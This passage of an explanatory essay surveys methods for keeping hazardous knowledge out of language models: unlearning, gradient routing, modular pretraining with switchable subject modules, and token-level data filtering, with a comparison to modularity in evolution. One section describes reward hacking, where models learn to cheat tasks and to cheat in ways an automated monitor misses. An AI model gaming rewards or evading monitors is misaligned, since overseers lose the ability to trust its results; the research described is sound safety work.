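RMU's weakness is consistent with a later finding about methods applied to models that have already been trained. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

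To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved weights for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, the equivalent of less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text had leaked into the shared weights. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest was tiny by current standards.

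### Larger models and other behaviors

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward network:

output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ moduleᵢ(x)

Here mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The researchers used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module and sometimes trained the shared weights too. A single model could then replace several models with different abilities. For example, a company could leave the virology module on for vaccine researchers and turn it off for everyone else.

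At every size, turning modules off gave results close to those from filtering the data. As the models grew, both methods removed more of the unwanted ability relative to an ordinary model. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so those results are less certain.

To test the effect of missing labels, the researchers labeled only half of the text. They measured the ability that remained on the unwanted subjects as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would have given the same performance. The ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

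When all the text had labels, a simpler method worked about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model without text on the four subjects, froze its weights and trained a LoRA adapter for each subject. But performance generally fell when they turned on several adapters at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together.

Most kinds of misbehavior are harder to label than subjects such as virology. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a task by cheating. If developers penalize the cheating that an automated monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead let the model learn from detected cheating only through an added set of weights, which they deleted after training. The accompanying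 paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports that deleting these weights reduced or stopped the cheating in models with 135 million to 8 billion weights, while the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks. Deletion could also prevent cheating that the monitor could not detect, as absorption would predict.

These methods are still experimental. Some Anthropic researchers worked on GRAM, but the company had not applied it to any of its Claude models when it described the work. Anthropic also warned that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

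### Leaving the data out

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning harmful knowledge, so that it doesn't have to be removed later. The strongest case for filtering is *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford filtered out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered out, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and about the same on other subjects.

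Filtering is also hard to undo by retraining. The best filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to recover as a model treated with RMU. According to Rathi and Radford, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering had a similar advantage over other safeguards in a model with 6.9 billion weights.

A filter has to identify the unwanted text accurately. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it would have removed more than 8 percent of the training data. Gradient routing handles missed documents better than filtering does, and it lets developers keep a second version of the model with the knowledge intact. Filtering is simpler and wastes no computation on weights that developers will delete.

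A model that has never seen harmful text might also fail to recognize it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to detect unfamiliar words, which is enough to refuse every medical question but not to treat some differently from others.

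That shortcut is unlikely to work for toxicity, because most words in insults also appear in harmless text. Li and colleagues found that their models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of toxic text grew. A model that has to recognize abuse probably needs to learn from examples of it, so filtering seems better suited to specialized knowledge that a public model can do without.

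Separation would let developers include those examples, but recognition might depend on the same weights as the unwanted behavior. If so, turning off a module would remove both, and only the full version of the model could help moderators. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues mainly measured how well their models predicted text, so their results don't show whether this happens. Neither filtering nor separation is likely to protect against a user who supplies dangerous information in the prompt.

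### How separation evolves in organisms

Biologists have asked how modular pleiotropy, in which each gene mainly affects one group of related traits, arises. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) begins with the example of the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*. When researchers activated this gene in a fly's wings, legs and antennae, nearly complete eyes grew there. Modularity helps organisms adapt because a mutation that improves one function is less likely to damage another.

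Modules can form when separate traits come under the influence of the same genes, or when evolution weakens the links between traits that used to vary together. Wagner and Altenberg think the second has been more common in animals. Links could weaken when selection pushes one trait in a new direction while keeping the others the same, since this favors mutations that break the links. In their simulation, such changes built up slowly, over about 4,000 generations. Alternatively, genomes may tend to keep new genes that improve one function without disturbing the rest. Wagner and Altenberg stressed that they didn't know enough to judge how plausible these explanations were. A later paper, *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, still found no consensus.

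Simulated networks can perform well without being modular. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Clune and colleagues, who evolved small networks to recognize objects on the left and right of an image. The task divides naturally into two parts, but selection for performance alone produced networks that were not modular. Modular networks evolved when selection also favored fewer connections. In different simulations, however, Le Nagard and colleagues found that 1,296 of 1,368 adapting networks were more modular than chance would predict. Modularity evidently depends on the conditions under which a network develops as well as on the task.

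Selective gradient masking resembles selection that changes one trait while holding others steady. Training on biology articles changes the reserved weights but not the shared ones. Two models trained on the same articles can therefore differ in how easily their biology knowledge can be separated from the rest, because training kept the biology updates separate in only one of them.

The comparison with evolution fails in two ways. Natural selection doesn't act on future needs, so modularity spreads only when it is associated with something useful at the time, whereas engineers can choose a module's boundary before training because they already know what they may want to remove. Gradient descent also doesn't depend on random mutations, so entanglement is less of an obstacle to learning, and ordinary training is less likely to produce modules.

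Entanglement can be useful in organisms. In *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*, 85 percent of the first beneficial mutations from an earlier experiment improved growth in two supposedly distinct phases. Similarly, learning about one subject can help a language model with another, and strictly separating what it learns would lose some of that benefit.

### Weights with an assigned function

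Built-in separation undermines the argument that talk of weights "for" harm is incoherent because every weight in a network contributes to many behaviors. In Roland and colleagues' models, gradually increasing the virology module's output from zero to its normal level restored the model's virology ability and left its general performance unchanged. The module therefore affects that ability and is largely separable from the rest of the model. It also has something close to a selected function, because the researchers shaped it with virology text. Like any small set of weights, it can't produce the ability on its own.

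The module is still for virology rather than for harm, because the knowledge in it could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, depending on how they use the answers. The weights that Hu and colleagues added are closer to being weights for misbehavior, because their label marked cheating rather than a subject. In principle, developers could do the same with harmful answers, but they would need labels that distinguish those answers from legitimate ones on the same subjects.

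We also learn little from a model with built-in modules about where an ordinary model stores the same abilities. It is still meaningful to call Llama's harm weights "weights for harm", but because deleting them has side effects, that description is less accurate than "virology module" is for a part that researchers trained to hold virology.
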